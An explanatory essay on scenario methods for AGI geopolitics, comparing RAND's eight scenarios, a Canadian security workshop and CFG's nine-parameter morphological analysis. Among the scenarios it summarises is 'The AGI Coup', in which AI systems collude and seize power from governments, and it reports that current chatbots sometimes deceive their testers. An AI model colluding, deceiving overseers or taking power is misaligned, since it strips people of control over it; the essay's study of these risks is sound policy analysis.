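# Exploratory scenarios of how artificial general intelligence could change geopolitics

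## What an exploratory scenario is

An exploratory scenario is an account of what could happen under certain assumptions, and is not presented as likely. In "Cold War 2", one of eight scenarios that the American research organization RAND published in July 2025, the United States and China build artificial general intelligence (AGI) of about equal power, despite trying to keep chips and research from each other. The United States loses its clear economic and military edge. Rivalry over Taiwan, with autonomous aircraft and submarines on both sides, leaves the two governments little room to agree on safety.

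*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) explores futures with large consequences, some of them improbable, and does not try to pick out the most probable ones. It does not predict that the contest in "Cold War 2" will happen, only that it could if AGI stays so expensive that only big firms and states can build it, and if the United States cannot keep the means of building it to itself. A critic may doubt either assumption, or may accept both and doubt that the contest follows from them. Another scenario, "The Wild Frontier", drops the assumption of high cost. In it, companies, criminals and political radicals also have AGI, and both governments lose power.

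In these scenarios, AGI means AI that can perform any intellectual task that humans can. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would far outperform humans in every field, and in "The Wild Frontier" the less cautious developers also train ASI. A scenario writer also needs drivers, the uncertain factors whose possible values distinguish one scenario from another. RAND's main driver is centralization, the degree to which one actor or a small coalition, rather than many actors, develops AGI. In "Cold War 2", more than one country develops it. In "The New '90s", the United States is more than a year ahead of anyone else and decides who has access to AGI.

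A forecast, by contrast, gives a probability or a range for a defined future event or quantity, so it can be scored later. Pavel and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would automate all human tasks by 2047. "Cold War 2" cannot be scored like that, because it does not predict that the two countries will draw level. An exploratory scenario can therefore describe events its writers think unlikely. But such scenarios cannot build a track record, so readers have to judge them by their reasoning.

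### Predictive, exploratory and normative scenarios

Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, classify scenario studies by what the user wants to know. Predictive scenarios describe what will happen, exploratory scenarios describe what can happen, and normative scenarios describe how to reach a chosen goal.

One predictive question about AGI and the balance between the United States and China is which country will be ahead when AGI arrives, and by how much. The answer might be a single probability, such as the chance that a Chinese firm will be first, or a predictive scenario, which is a detailed account offered as a best guess, like *AI 2027* (April 2025). Predictions can also be conditional, such as an estimate of how far China's lag would shrink in two years if Washington lifted its export controls on advanced chips. FoAM's *Scenario methods*, a guide from a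 network of art and research studios, lists this type beside ordinary forecasts under Börjeson's name for it, "what if". What-if predictions are easily confused with exploratory scenarios because both begin with an "if", but an exploratory scenario describes what could happen rather than what would.

Exploratory scenarios describe what AGI could do to the balance of power, and one scenario is not enough. RAND presents several that cannot all come true, and does not ask the reader to choose among them. In one, the United States and China end level, and in another the United States pulls away. In "Authoritarian Advantage", AGI favors governments with centralized control, and Chinese influence spreads through Africa, Latin America and the Middle East while the United States is occupied with unemployment and disinformation at home. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China fears that it will fall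 behind permanently and threatens force against Taiwan before anyone has developed AGI.

Börjeson and colleagues further divide exploratory scenarios into external ones, which vary factors outside the user's control, and strategic ones, which vary the user's own choices. The same factor can fall into either category depending on the user. US export controls on chips, for example, are a choice for an official in Washington but largely outside the control of an official in Ottawa.

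A normative scenario starts from a chosen outcome and works back to what would have to happen first. The outcome might be that neither country attacks the other to stop its AGI programme. In RAND's "The Corked Bottle", the two powers sign a treaty after a serious AI accident and open their data centres to international monitoring, but the monitoring is patchy and both of them cheat. "The Corked Bottle" describes how unstable such a world would be, whereas a normative scenario would start from a treaty that held and work back to the inspections and concessions that could have produced it. *Choosing a Perspective on the Future*, an undated text from the Hudson Institute, the think tank that Herman Kahn helped to found, adds that the outcome may also be something to avoid, or something far-fetched such as total arms control. A writer may need some implausible steps to connect a far-fetched outcome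 to the present, and the text accepts these because they allow people to discuss an unlikely but important event.

Real studies mix the three kinds of scenario. RAND's interviewers asked their experts which futures seemed most likely, which is a predictive question, and the report closes with the hope that readers will see which futures to steer toward and which to avoid. Börjeson and colleagues expect this mixing, and there is nothing wrong with it, but readers need to notice which question each sentence answers. Not everyone accepts the threefold division. Börjeson and colleagues kept the wide meaning of "scenario" because so many practitioners use it, though they concede that Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener would have refused to call a prediction a scenario.

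### Where the method came from

Kahn studied nuclear war at RAND in the 1950s. According to Millett, in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, he laid out alternative paths to a war with the Soviet Union and so persuaded the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes, some better than others. Millett likens these scenarios to the synopsis of a play or film. Part of Kahn's difficulty was that nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* defines a scenario in words close to those Kahn published in 1962. It recommends scenarios, among other things, as artificial "case histories" that partly make up for the lack of real ones. It also says that a story makes analysts deal with details and with how events interact, which they can skip in an abstract discussion.

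*Scenarios* (1985), by Pierre Wack, describes how Shell came to use scenarios. Wack ran the part of the oil company's planning group that studied the business environment from 1971 to 1981. Shell's planning system of 1965 looked six years ahead, and its many cases all assumed more of the same. Wack thought forecasts were dangerous because they had worked well enough in the steady 1950s and 1960s but fail at turning points, when a company most needs them. He gives an example from economics. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1 percent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 percent. Shell's own long-range studies suggested that the oil market was about to change from a buyers' market to a sellers' market. If so, the forecasts used in its planning system were probably wrong. Shell tried scenarios alongside the old system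 in 1971 and recommended them to the whole group in 1973.

The introduction to Wack's article credits the scenarios with preparing Shell's managers for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its date. This account comes from the company's own planner and his publisher, twelve years later, and we can't compare it with how Shell would have done without scenarios. Much of the method's fame rests on this nearly correct prediction, which is awkward because its defenders deny that correct predictions are the point. Harvard Business Review (2013), looking back on the same episode, held that Shell's kind of planning had never really been about prediction.

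Wack also said bluntly that his team's first scenarios did little. The team gave top management four: one without surprises, one in which the oil states' tax take tripled, one in which economic growth halved, and one in which demand shifted to coal and nuclear power. The set was consistent and covered a wide range, but the managers could do nothing with it. Wack wrote that the aim of such exploratory scenarios was "not action but understanding". He then built what he called decision scenarios on top of them, with a closer study of what each oil producer wanted. Wack therefore used "exploratory" for an early stage of the work. His decision scenarios are also exploratory in Börjeson and colleagues' sense, because they still describe what can happen. His criticism applies to any set of scenarios that only lays out the obvious uncertainties.

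RAND researchers later studied how people can make a decision together when they cannot agree on the odds. This work led to assumption-based planning, which identifies the assumptions a plan rests on, and then to methods for deciding under deep uncertainty, a condition in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works or what probabilities to use. One of these methods, robust decision making, compares policies across many assumed futures. RAND has since applied the idea to competition in AI with a computer model of rival blocs. The model tracks how advanced each bloc's AI is, how widely it is deployed, and how much hardware and capital the bloc has built up. Because many of the key factors are deeply uncertain, the researchers ran the model under a range of assumptions. Under some conditions the rivals converge, and under others the gap grows until nobody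 can close it.

*Choosing a Perspective on the Future* gives an older illustration of the same condition. A gambler can calculate the odds at a fair dice table and make a sensible guess at the racetrack, but he can do neither if he does not know how many dice are in play, which horses are running or what counts as winning. AGI comes fairly close to that last case. Analysts dispute what would count as AGI. They also do not know who the main actors will be, and Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *AI and Geopolitics*, thought that AI systems might become geopolitical actors alongside states and companies. As for winning, the experts RAND interviewed for the 2025 report generally disliked the idea that the United States would simply win or lose. A survey can still produce an estimate such as 50 percent by 2047, but the estimate does not remove the uncertainty if the respondents disagree about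 how AGI would work.

### Why analysts use it for AGI

Analysts usually justify using scenarios by the lack of precedent. No state has ever dealt with machines that match people at every intellectual task, so there are no past cases from which to estimate how states would respond, and a scenario supplies an invented one. History still offers partial precedents, and Pavel and colleagues use them throughout. For "Mushroom Cloud Computing", they draw on Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941, when its government believed that American sanctions were strangling the country. They then list how China differs, including its nuclear weapons and deep ties to the world economy. An invented case lets an analyst explore how such differences might affect events, but it adds no evidence, however vivid it is, and inventing more wars doesn't help anyone estimate how often wars happen.

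Reports on the geopolitics of AGI define the term differently. RAND's eight scenarios concern AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, which Mitre and Predd wrote for a RAND initiative on the subject, requires human-level or better cognition across "a wide variety of tasks". *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, uses almost the same wording and takes no position on whether or when AGI will come. A system that matched people at most office work but failed at the rest might meet the looser definitions but would not meet the strict one, so two officials could agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived. Mitre and Predd call the threshold unknown and possibly unknowable. Scenario writers can avoid some of this problem by describing what the machines in their story do, so that the story holds whether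 or not a reader calls them AGI. But nobody can score a forecast of AGI until the parties agree on what would count.

Forecasters also have a short track record on AGI. Questions about it mostly remain unresolved, so it is hard to tell good forecasters from bad ones. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) reviews the methods people have used to anticipate the future of AI and finds none that predicts reliably. Avin writes that experts' predictions tend to fare poorly because of partial perspectives, nonlinear trends and unnoticed feedback, among other causes. Surveys record what experts believe but not why, and the experts could all be wrong in the same direction. He makes a modest case for exploration, arguing that it widens the range of futures people consider, so fewer come as a surprise, and gives them a common language for debating which to aim for. Scenarios serve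 a different purpose from forecasts, and none of this shows that they predict better. An official who has to decide this year how much to spend will still want some idea of the odds.

Pavel and colleagues also quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor, "There is a tendency in our planning to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable." Schelling argued that a contingency planners have not considered seriously looks strange to them, so they assume it is improbable and continue to ignore it. A written scenario interrupts this cycle by making the contingency familiar enough to assess. For example, "Chinese Surprise", one of the four scenarios in RAND's 2023 paper, describes China producing a major new advance in AI, which the experts consulted for the paper agreed was highly unlikely.

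Schelling's warning is a reason to examine a strange contingency before dismissing it. It doesn't show that such contingencies are probable, and most of those that planners might imagine will never happen. To justify spending money on one, Pavel and colleagues add that even a small chance of catastrophe can deserve a response. Mitre and Predd similarly argue that a government that assumes AGI won't arrive risks having no ideas when it does. Their argument supports doing some thinking in advance, but it doesn't establish which futures to think about or how much attention to take from other dangers.

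The Hudson Institute text responds to the complaint that scenarios may be so far from reality that they mislead. It argues that critics cannot be sure what is unrealistic about a future that nobody knows, and that when a scenario is foolish, the fault lies with that scenario and not with the method. This is fair, but readers still need a way to tell foolish scenarios from sound ones. Plausibility is the obvious test, but a weak one. The text advises writers to aim for it, but also warns them not to stick to the most plausible cases, because history keeps producing events that most observers would have found implausible beforehand. Much therefore depends on how openly writers state their assumptions and how carefully they reason from them.

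Governments use exploratory scenarios. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) presents five scenarios that officials can use to test their assumptions. An earlier edition stated explicitly that its scenarios were not predictions.

Three other exercises are the main cases here. RAND's eight scenarios of July 2025 assume that AGI is possible and will be transformative, and explore who gains and loses power. RAND revised them after 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts. In the same month, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) published five scenarios in *Advanced AI* for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. In one, "Plateau", AI hits technical limits and never becomes general. The third exercise, *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), reports on a workshop held by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, and Canada's Privy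 Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister. Its main finding is that governments must prepare for the full range of AI futures, including AGI or ASI within five years.

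## Setting the question and the fixed assumptions

Before writing any scenarios, all three teams had to decide whose choices they wanted to inform, how far ahead to look, what would count as AGI, and what would stay the same in every scenario. These decisions fill only a few pages, but they exclude whole categories of futures. A reader who skips those pages may assume that the excluded futures are impossible.

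### Whose decision, and by when

RAND writes for American policymakers. Pavel and colleagues sort the outcomes by whether AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because people halt its development. They also mention a fifth outcome, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain power relative to the rest of the world, but they include it in the first two because such gains tend to favor one side. A government that uses the eight scenarios also adopts this American framing, even though the fifth outcome may matter most to an official in Ottawa or Brussels.

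That question changed during the project. RAND's interviewers told the experts that the project was about how the world might govern AGI, and offered them futures labeled "Governance Wins" and "Governance Loses". The published scenarios are about who gains power. These are different questions, since a well-governed AGI could still leave the United States weaker than China.

The Canadian workshop served national security officials. About 30 people, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from industry, met in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The organizers chose scenarios to highlight neglected dangers, so even those with explosive economic growth carry a risk of war or tyranny. *AI National Security Scenarios* is therefore a poor guide to how large the benefits might be, which a finance ministry would also want to know. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) wrote for policymakers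 in general and looked for uncertain factors that could change very large decisions, such as where to invest billions or what to include in an international agreement on AI.

The workshop looked ahead to 2030. An end date helps officials judge what will be ready by then, but it excludes slower effects. The Canadian report compares AI with electricity, which businesses took time to adopt, and predicts that existing systems will keep changing economies for years even if they never improve. RAND gives no date for AGI, so its scenarios can't turn out to be late, but readers can't tell whether "Cold War 2" would begin before or after a chip factory now under construction opens. CFG's date, April 2025, marks the last events its team took into account, not the end of its scenarios.

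*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), a RAND report for the US Army, ties the planning horizon to how long a response takes. If an assumption could fail in 25 years and the remedy takes eight, nobody needs to act for another 17 years, so planners can leave that failure out. If the assumption could fail in 20 years and the remedy also takes 20, work has to start today, so the horizon has to reach that far. By this rule, a 2030 horizon suits decisions about cyber defenses but is probably too near for a government deciding whether to build its own chip industry.

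### What counts as AGI

Pavel and colleagues loosen RAND's strict definition of AGI in a footnote, saying they are less interested in defining AGI than in the effects of "very capable AI or AGI". Readers therefore have to judge which events require AGI. The autonomous submarines in "Cold War 2" might not, but "The AGI Coup", in which AI systems take power from governments, requires clearly superhuman machines.

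*AI National Security Scenarios* defines AGI as AI that matches or beats people at "most or all" relevant mental abilities, so a machine with a few persistent weaknesses could qualify. It defines ASI inconsistently, either as AI that far surpasses people at most or all of these abilities or as AI more capable than all of humanity combined, which is a much more demanding standard.

CFG instead uses several narrower thresholds. One is AI that could speed up the whole AI research and development process at least threefold, even if nobody uses it that way. A system that could do this but could not negotiate a treaty would meet this threshold but not RAND's definition of AGI. A government that waited to act until AI met RAND's definition could therefore miss the moment that worries CFG, when AI starts to improve itself. In an exercise called Two Moonshots, participants' recommendations changed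 with the definition of AGI.

Narrow thresholds also have a drawback, because developers can train systems specifically to meet them. CFG defines useful AI agents partly by their scores on GAIA and WebArena, two tests of how well AI carries out tasks on its own. A system that did well on both might still be of little use to an employer.

### What every scenario takes for granted

RAND assumes that AGI is possible even in the two scenarios where it never arrives, because in both people stop its development before the technology can fail or succeed. RAND's scenarios therefore can't show an official how much would be lost by spending heavily on AGI if progress ran out. The other two exercises do consider progress running out, CFG in "Plateau" and the Canadian workshop in both a plateau and a complete stall.

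Other assumptions vary between the RAND scenarios. Developers keep control of AGI in "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads" but lose it in "The AGI Coup". Readers can learn from this contrast, but they can easily stop noticing an assumption that is the same in every scenario.

Writers can also fix an assumption by discarding scenarios. CFG discarded every future in which the United States and China enter an all-out AI race before AI can speed up its own development, on the ground that governments would not see enough at stake. Pavel and colleagues give a reason to doubt this when they discuss "Mushroom Cloud Computing", arguing that beliefs about AGI's strategic value could drive governments into conflict, whatever AGI can actually do. Nobody has evidence to settle the matter, but the CFG scenarios leave out a race that starts from a mistaken belief.

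### Assumption-based planning, step by step

RAND developed assumption-based planning for an Army exercise that looked up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been extrapolating trends to a most likely world, and the Soviet collapse had just shown how unreliable that was. Dewar and colleagues start from an existing plan and identify its assumptions. Their five steps apply readily to a plan such as "export controls keep the US lead" once the plan has a date and a measure. Suppose Washington restricts China's access to advanced AI chips and expects this to keep American developers more than a year ahead until 2030.

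The planners first look for important assumptions. In this method, an assumption is a claim about the future that underlies the plan, and it is important if its failure would force major changes. Dewar's 2002 book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls such assumptions "load-bearing". Many are unstated. The Army team read the documents for a draft doctrine, questioned the people who wrote them, and found 23 assumptions of all kinds, eight of them implicit. The export-control plan has at least six assumptions that look load-bearing, and Pavel and colleagues discuss all of them in their eight scenarios. One is that leading AI will continue to need vast numbers of advanced chips.

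Next, the planners ask which of these assumptions are vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event, even an unlikely one, could make them false before the horizon. Dewar and colleagues warn that "without a planning time horizon, every assumption is vulnerable", since anything can change eventually. To stop experts from extending current trends, the Army team asked them to imagine waking after 30 years asleep. The experts could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army did in it, and their questions showed which changes they thought possible. An AI expert who woke in 2030 might ask whether a small company can train AGI. If the answer could plausibly be yes, the assumption about chips is vulnerable.

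The third step is to define signposts, which are events or thresholds that indicate an assumption has become more or less vulnerable. A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake. One cheap Chinese model would be a poor signpost, because its developer might have understated the cost or used smuggled chips. Several independent teams matching a leading model with far fewer chips would be much better evidence.

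The last two steps produce shaping actions, which try to control whether the assumption fails, and hedging actions, which prepare for the failure. In Dewar's example of a dinner date and an unreliable car, repairing the car is shaping and arranging to borrow a neighbor's is hedging. Hedging takes more work because planners have to imagine a world in which the assumption has failed, make a new plan for it, and then pick out what they should do now.

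The table applies these steps to the plan. Its assumptions come from Pavel and colleagues, while the signposts and most of the actions are illustrative examples.

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI still needs vast numbers of advanced chips | Independent teams match a leading model with far fewer chips | Guard research methods that save on chips | Strengthen defenses against many groups with AGI |
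| China cannot make or buy enough chips elsewhere | Chinese factories produce advanced chips in volume | Pursue smugglers and restrict chipmaking equipment | Prepare for a China with equal AI, including talks on accidents |
| Allies keep restricting their own sales | An allied government licenses sales that Washington would refuse | Offer allies market access and joint research | Draft narrower controls that Washington can enforce alone |
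| Rivals cannot steal or download an equivalent model | A stolen or freely available model comes within a year of the best | Tighten security at AI companies | Ready banks and power grids for attacks that use such a model |
| A technical lead brings national power | Chinese firms and forces do as well with slightly older AI | Speed up the use of AI in American industry and government | Keep military strengths that do not depend on the lead |
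| Beijing will not use force to escape the controls | China rehearses a blockade of Taiwan and cites the controls | Keep a crisis channel open and offer limited access | Build chip factories outside Taiwan |

The actions in the table don't all have to happen at once. Dewar and colleagues ask how soon the assumption could fail, whether anyone would see the failure coming, and how long the action takes. Lawyers can draft narrower controls quickly, and an ally's change of policy would probably be visible, so narrower controls can wait. But chip factories take years to build and a blockade might come with little warning, so a government that wants factories as a hedge has to start before the signpost appears.

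The actions can also conflict. Pursuing smugglers helps keep chips out of China, but it adds to the pressure that leads Beijing to threaten Taiwan in "Mushroom Cloud Computing". A hedge can also undo a shaping action. Dewar and colleagues compare this to meeting a wild animal, where backing away to get a head start may invite an attack that standing firm might have prevented. If Washington openly prepared for China to match its AI, allies might conclude that the controls were failing and stop enforcing them.

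The method takes failures one at a time because six assumptions can fail in 63 different combinations, too many for any planning staff to examine. This shortcut is risky here because some of the failures go together. If allies resume their sales, for example, China gets its chips. Dewar and colleagues allow exceptions for combinations with clearly important joint effects, and this combination seems to qualify.

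The evidence that the method works is thin and comes from the people who developed it. They admit that nothing in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and propose to judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. Dewar describes a manufacturer whose plans in late 2000 seemed to assume that the economy would keep booming. Its head of planning agreed to think about a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished. Dewar says the company was unprepared but not entirely surprised.

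### What RAND took from the method

Pavel and colleagues write only that they "drew inspiration" from assumption-based planning. Dewar's planners start with a plan and identify the assumptions it depends on, while the AGI report starts with an imagined future and lists the assumptions that would have to be true for it to happen.

They only partly address how vulnerable the assumptions are. They acknowledge, for example, that a technical lead in AI may not bring a geopolitical advantage, because a country close behind might do just as well. But they set no time horizon, so they cannot separate the assumptions that could fail soon enough to matter from those that could not.

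Pavel and colleagues promise signposts in their methods section, but their scenarios name none. The closest they come is in "The Corked Bottle", where governments watch each other for scientific breakthroughs or sudden growth that might reveal a breach of the treaty. They mention shaping actions in passing, such as unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts to reduce the risk of war in "Cold War 2". Hedging actions hardly appear. They say Washington would have to invest more itself if AGI proves unprofitable, but that isn't a hedge because it would begin only after the failure.

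Most of these gaps exist because RAND had no particular plan to protect and chose not to make specific recommendations from each scenario's assumptions. Dewar warns in his book that scenarios outsiders write without involving the organization are often hard to connect to its decisions. An official with a plan can still use the eight scenarios as material for hedging. For example, "The Wild Frontier" describes a world in which the chip controls have failed and powerful models have spread, but the official would have to make the new plan for that world.

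### How a baseline ages

Every scenario also starts from a description of the present, which in AI quickly becomes outdated. Pavel and colleagues described the systems of mid-2025. They cited the high scores of OpenAI's o1 on PhD-level exams and quoted the company's warning that its latest models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

By late 2026, developers had released more capable models, so these examples no longer show what the best AI can do. This progress makes it easier to believe that AGI is possible, though no exam can show that a machine can do every intellectual task. It also doesn't necessarily mean that AI has met CFG's threshold for automated research. Even if a developer reports that its models do a large share of its research, they may not have tripled its speed.

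"The AGI Coup" assumes that AI systems can collude on a larger scale than researchers had demonstrated by 2025. Newer systems could provide more direct evidence for this assumption, for example if a large group of AI agents coordinated an attack that nobody had asked for. The scenario would still depend on the further assumption that such systems could overthrow governments.

How a scenario describes the present affects how well it ages. In the Canadian "Stall", AI in 2030 is barely better than it is "today", but the workshop took place in March 2025 and the published text refers to AI freezing at its 2026 level. The stall has already failed to happen if counted from the workshop, but is still possible if counted from publication. Fixed thresholds avoid this problem, but events can still resolve uncertainties while a team is working. CFG's first list of 25 uncertain factors included the US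 presidential election of November 2024, which took place about three months after the project began. The team revised its scenarios for major developments until the cutoff in April 2025, and readers have to account for later ones themselves.

Much of what RAND assumes is not outdated. Better models and exam scores do not show whether a technical lead brings national power, whether AGI would favor attackers over defenders, whether it would suit authoritarian governments better than democracies, or how long Japan and South Korea would keep restricting chip sales to China.

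## Choosing the uncertainties and combining them

Once a team has settled its question, it has to choose which uncertain factors will vary between scenarios. Teams can usually name dozens, and each one they keep multiplies the number of possible futures. RAND combined one factor with a list of outcomes, the Canadian workshop combined three factors, and CFG combined nine.

### RAND's two axes

Scenario teams often work with two drivers. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a typical workshop, in which participants pick the two factors they consider most uncertain and cross them to get four themes. Its example, simplified from Shell's 1972 exercise, crosses whether the oil producers' cartel acts together or splits with whether the Middle East is at peace or at war. For AGI, a team might cross the number of developers, few or many, with whether people can control what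 the developers build. Such a grid is easy to remember and makes the differences between scenarios easy to see. But every other factor either stays fixed or varies between scenarios without being labeled.

Pavel and colleagues also use two axes, which they drew from their interviews and the literature. The rows of their grid show the degree of centralization, and the columns show the geopolitical outcome.

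| | AGI strengthens the United States | AGI strengthens US adversaries | AGI weakens both | AGI development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several actors race closely** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **One actor leads** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

They chose centralization because their interviewees regularly named it as important and because governments can influence it, for example through export controls on chips. Sharing research can concentrate development if it happens within a formal coalition, or spread it if the collaboration is open.

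The columns of RAND's grid show whether AGI strengthens the United States, which is the result American officials most want to know about. Whether a cartel holds together, by contrast, is a cause of what happens next. A writer combining two causes can work out what would follow if both were true, but a writer using RAND's grid already knows who gains and has to find assumptions that lead to that result.

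An official who worries about American decline will therefore find it in the grid, whereas a grid of two causes might produce four futures in which the United States does well. But the grid does not show which factors separate one column from the next. "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads" and "Cold War 2" are side by side, and they differ in large part in whether Washington and its allies keep chips and research from China. An ordinary grid could use that factor as an axis, but here readers have to find it in the text. Pavel and colleagues also consider how industry and government work together, whether AGI suits authoritarian governments better than liberal ones, and how much states want global rules, but only in the scenarios where they think these factors matter most. And because every outcome appears in both rows, readers cannot tell from the grid alone how much centralization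 matters.

Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the axes also affect each other, and they discuss the interaction in each scenario. Cheaper training makes it harder for one country to dominate. Influence also runs the other way. For example, a government that fears a rival might merge its AI companies into one project, which would move the world from the upper row to the lower.

The last column fits poorly with the others. Three columns cover who gains or loses power, while the fourth covers futures in which nobody builds AGI. Pavel and colleagues define the fourth as a future in which AGI has no impact on geopolitics, yet it includes "Mushroom Cloud Computing", which their grid labels "War". The definition works only if it excludes the effects of trying to build AGI.

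### The Canadian workshop's three variables

RAND's upper row includes both a contest between two governments and a world in which criminals have AGI. The Canadian workshop separated these cases. *AI National Security Scenarios* gives three possibilities for the number of actors at the frontier of AI: many, such as ten or more companies with similar systems; two, such as one project each in the United States and China; or one, with a lead that nobody can close. It combines these with two levels of controllability and five levels of capability in 2030, from a stall to ASI, for a total of 30 combinations.

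All three variables are causes, so the organizers could ask what would follow from a combination without fixing the answer beforehand. Thirty combinations still fit in one table, and a reader who dislikes the organizers' selection can pick another cell. The third variable justifies the extra cells because it separates two dangers. If people can control ASI, two rival owners might go to war, while a single owner might become a tyrant. A grid of capability and control alone would put both cases in the same cell.

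The organizers greatly simplified the other variables. They reduced controllability to two extremes, although they describe current AI as somewhere in between, with useful chatbots that are less predictable than simpler tools and sometimes deceive their testers. They also warn that many systems can together produce a result nobody wants even if each obeys its users, so high controllability does not mean that people control the outcome. They define capability as the level AI reaches by a given date. The report notes that an organizer could replace 2030 with 2027 or 2035 and keep the same five levels, because only their likelihood would change. This makes the table easy to reuse, but it doesn't show whether ASI arrives after a decade of warning or after six months.

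The variables are not independent either. The report lists events that could leave one actor in front, including a project that automates AI research and makes decades of progress in a few months. The fastest rise in capability therefore makes a single leader more likely.

The more serious gap for a study of geopolitics is that none of the three variables describes relations between states. The report puts the geopolitical context in a long list of variables that it mostly sets aside, along with pandemics, trade crises and the speed at which businesses adopt AI. It treats rivalry and governance as areas that AI affects. To compare a two-power world with and without a treaty, a government would have to add a fourth variable, which would double the table to 60 combinations.

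### CFG's nine yes-or-no parameters

Morphological analysis lets analysts consider many drivers at once. They list the possible values of each driver, form every combination, and remove those that are inconsistent or irrelevant. CFG chose it because it can handle more than two axes, and cites its use in Norwegian security planning. While the project was under way, the UK government published an earlier edition of its 2030 scenarios, which CFG says used the same approach. This made the team more confident in its choice, though another team's use of the method shows only that it is practical.

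To shorten its first list of 25 parameters, the team looked for those in the middle of the causal chain. It wanted each remaining parameter to add something new, so it dropped upstream parameters, which matter mainly through their influence on others, and downstream ones, which mainly result from others. For example, it dropped public backlash against AI as upstream because backlash would act mainly by slowing development or prompting a treaty, and job losses as downstream because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. The published lists name ten upstream and three downstream parameters. Together with the nine remaining parameters, these total 22, which leaves three of the original 25 unaccounted for.

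Some of these removals rest on large assumptions. CFG classed a Chinese invasion or blockade of Taiwan as upstream, so it is not among the nine, although an invasion occurs in one of the published endings. The team classed "decisive strategic advantage", meaning AI that can undermine nuclear deterrence, as downstream because it thought ASI would probably bring it. Whether ASI would do so is one of the main disputes in the subject, and the team partly assumed an answer by leaving it off the list.

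The nine remaining parameters each have a threshold:

| Parameter | What "yes" means |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI reliably does common mental tasks of more than five steps on its own |
| Automated research | AI could speed up AI research and development at least threefold |
| Guardrails | Safeguards on closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | A known method keeps AI to its developer's goals even when people can no longer judge its work |
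| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations |
| Escalating rivalry | The US and Chinese governments have both launched big projects to gain a decisive advantage through AI |
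| Safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, accept binding limits on the development of advanced AI |

Yes-or-no values keep the arithmetic simple, but they impose sharp cutoffs on things that change gradually. An American lead counts as narrow at eleven months but not at thirteen. Cutoffs can also go out of date. CFG estimates that the largest training run of 2024 used 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations and assumes that such runs initially grow by a factor of 2.5 to 3.5 a year. At that pace the leading models would pass 10²⁷ operations within a year or two, and an open-weight model that counts as "powerful" might soon be ordinary.

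### From 512 combinations to 210

Nine yes-or-no parameters give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The methodology page lists four kinds of combination to exclude. Applying these exclusions in order gives the following counts.

| Combination excluded | Removed | Left | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 512 | |
| No automated research and no scalable alignment | 128 | 384 | Alignment matters less |
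| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead and no safety agreement | 48 | 336 | Close to a contradiction |
| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | 84 | 252 | Less relevant to policy |
| Escalating rivalry without automated research | 42 | 210 | Unrealistic |

The alignment rule fixes two parameters, so it removes a quarter of the 512 futures. The front-runner rule fixes three others and removes an eighth of what is left. The open-weight rule fixes two more and removes a quarter of the remainder, leaving 252. The rivalry rule removes less than a quarter of these because the alignment rule has already removed many of the futures without automated research. Of the 84 such futures that remain, half have an escalating rivalry, and removing these 42 leaves 210.

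A second calculation confirms the total. No rule involves useful agents, so both values of that parameter remain. The rules allow five of the eight combinations of automated research, alignment and rivalry. They also allow seven of the eight combinations of the front-runner, the US lead and the agreement, and three of the four combinations of open weights and guardrails. Multiplying these gives 2 × 5 × 7 × 3 = 210 combinations.

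The rules also remove more slow futures than fast ones. Half of the original 512 combinations include automated research, but 168 of the remaining 210 do. Those 168 could together be less likely than the other 42, but an analyst who looks through the list for interesting futures will mostly see fast ones.

Only the front-runner rule comes close to removing something impossible. If an American company is a year ahead of everyone, it is also a year ahead of China, so the US lead cannot be narrow. But if the front-runner is Chinese, the best American developer is behind it and so also counts as "less than a year ahead". The rule removes that future unless a safety agreement exists, even though that future is close to RAND's "Authoritarian Advantage". If CFG had applied only this rule, 448 combinations would remain.

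The other exclusions are judgments. CFG reasons that without automated research, AI is less likely to become capable enough for misalignment to be a major danger. That is a reason to stop distinguishing between solved and unsolved alignment in such futures. The rule instead removes those with unsolved alignment, so every remaining future without automated research has a working alignment method, which the team surely didn't intend. The rivalry rule depends on the prediction that governments would not race until they could foresee the gains, which is doubtful for reasons given earlier.

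The team says it left out futures in which open-weight models are harmless because it found misuse more relevant to policy and wanted a manageable number of scenarios, not because those futures were unlikely. This choice may suit an official preparing for attacks. But an official deciding whether to allow such models would see only futures with large-scale misuse, and might conclude that it always occurs.

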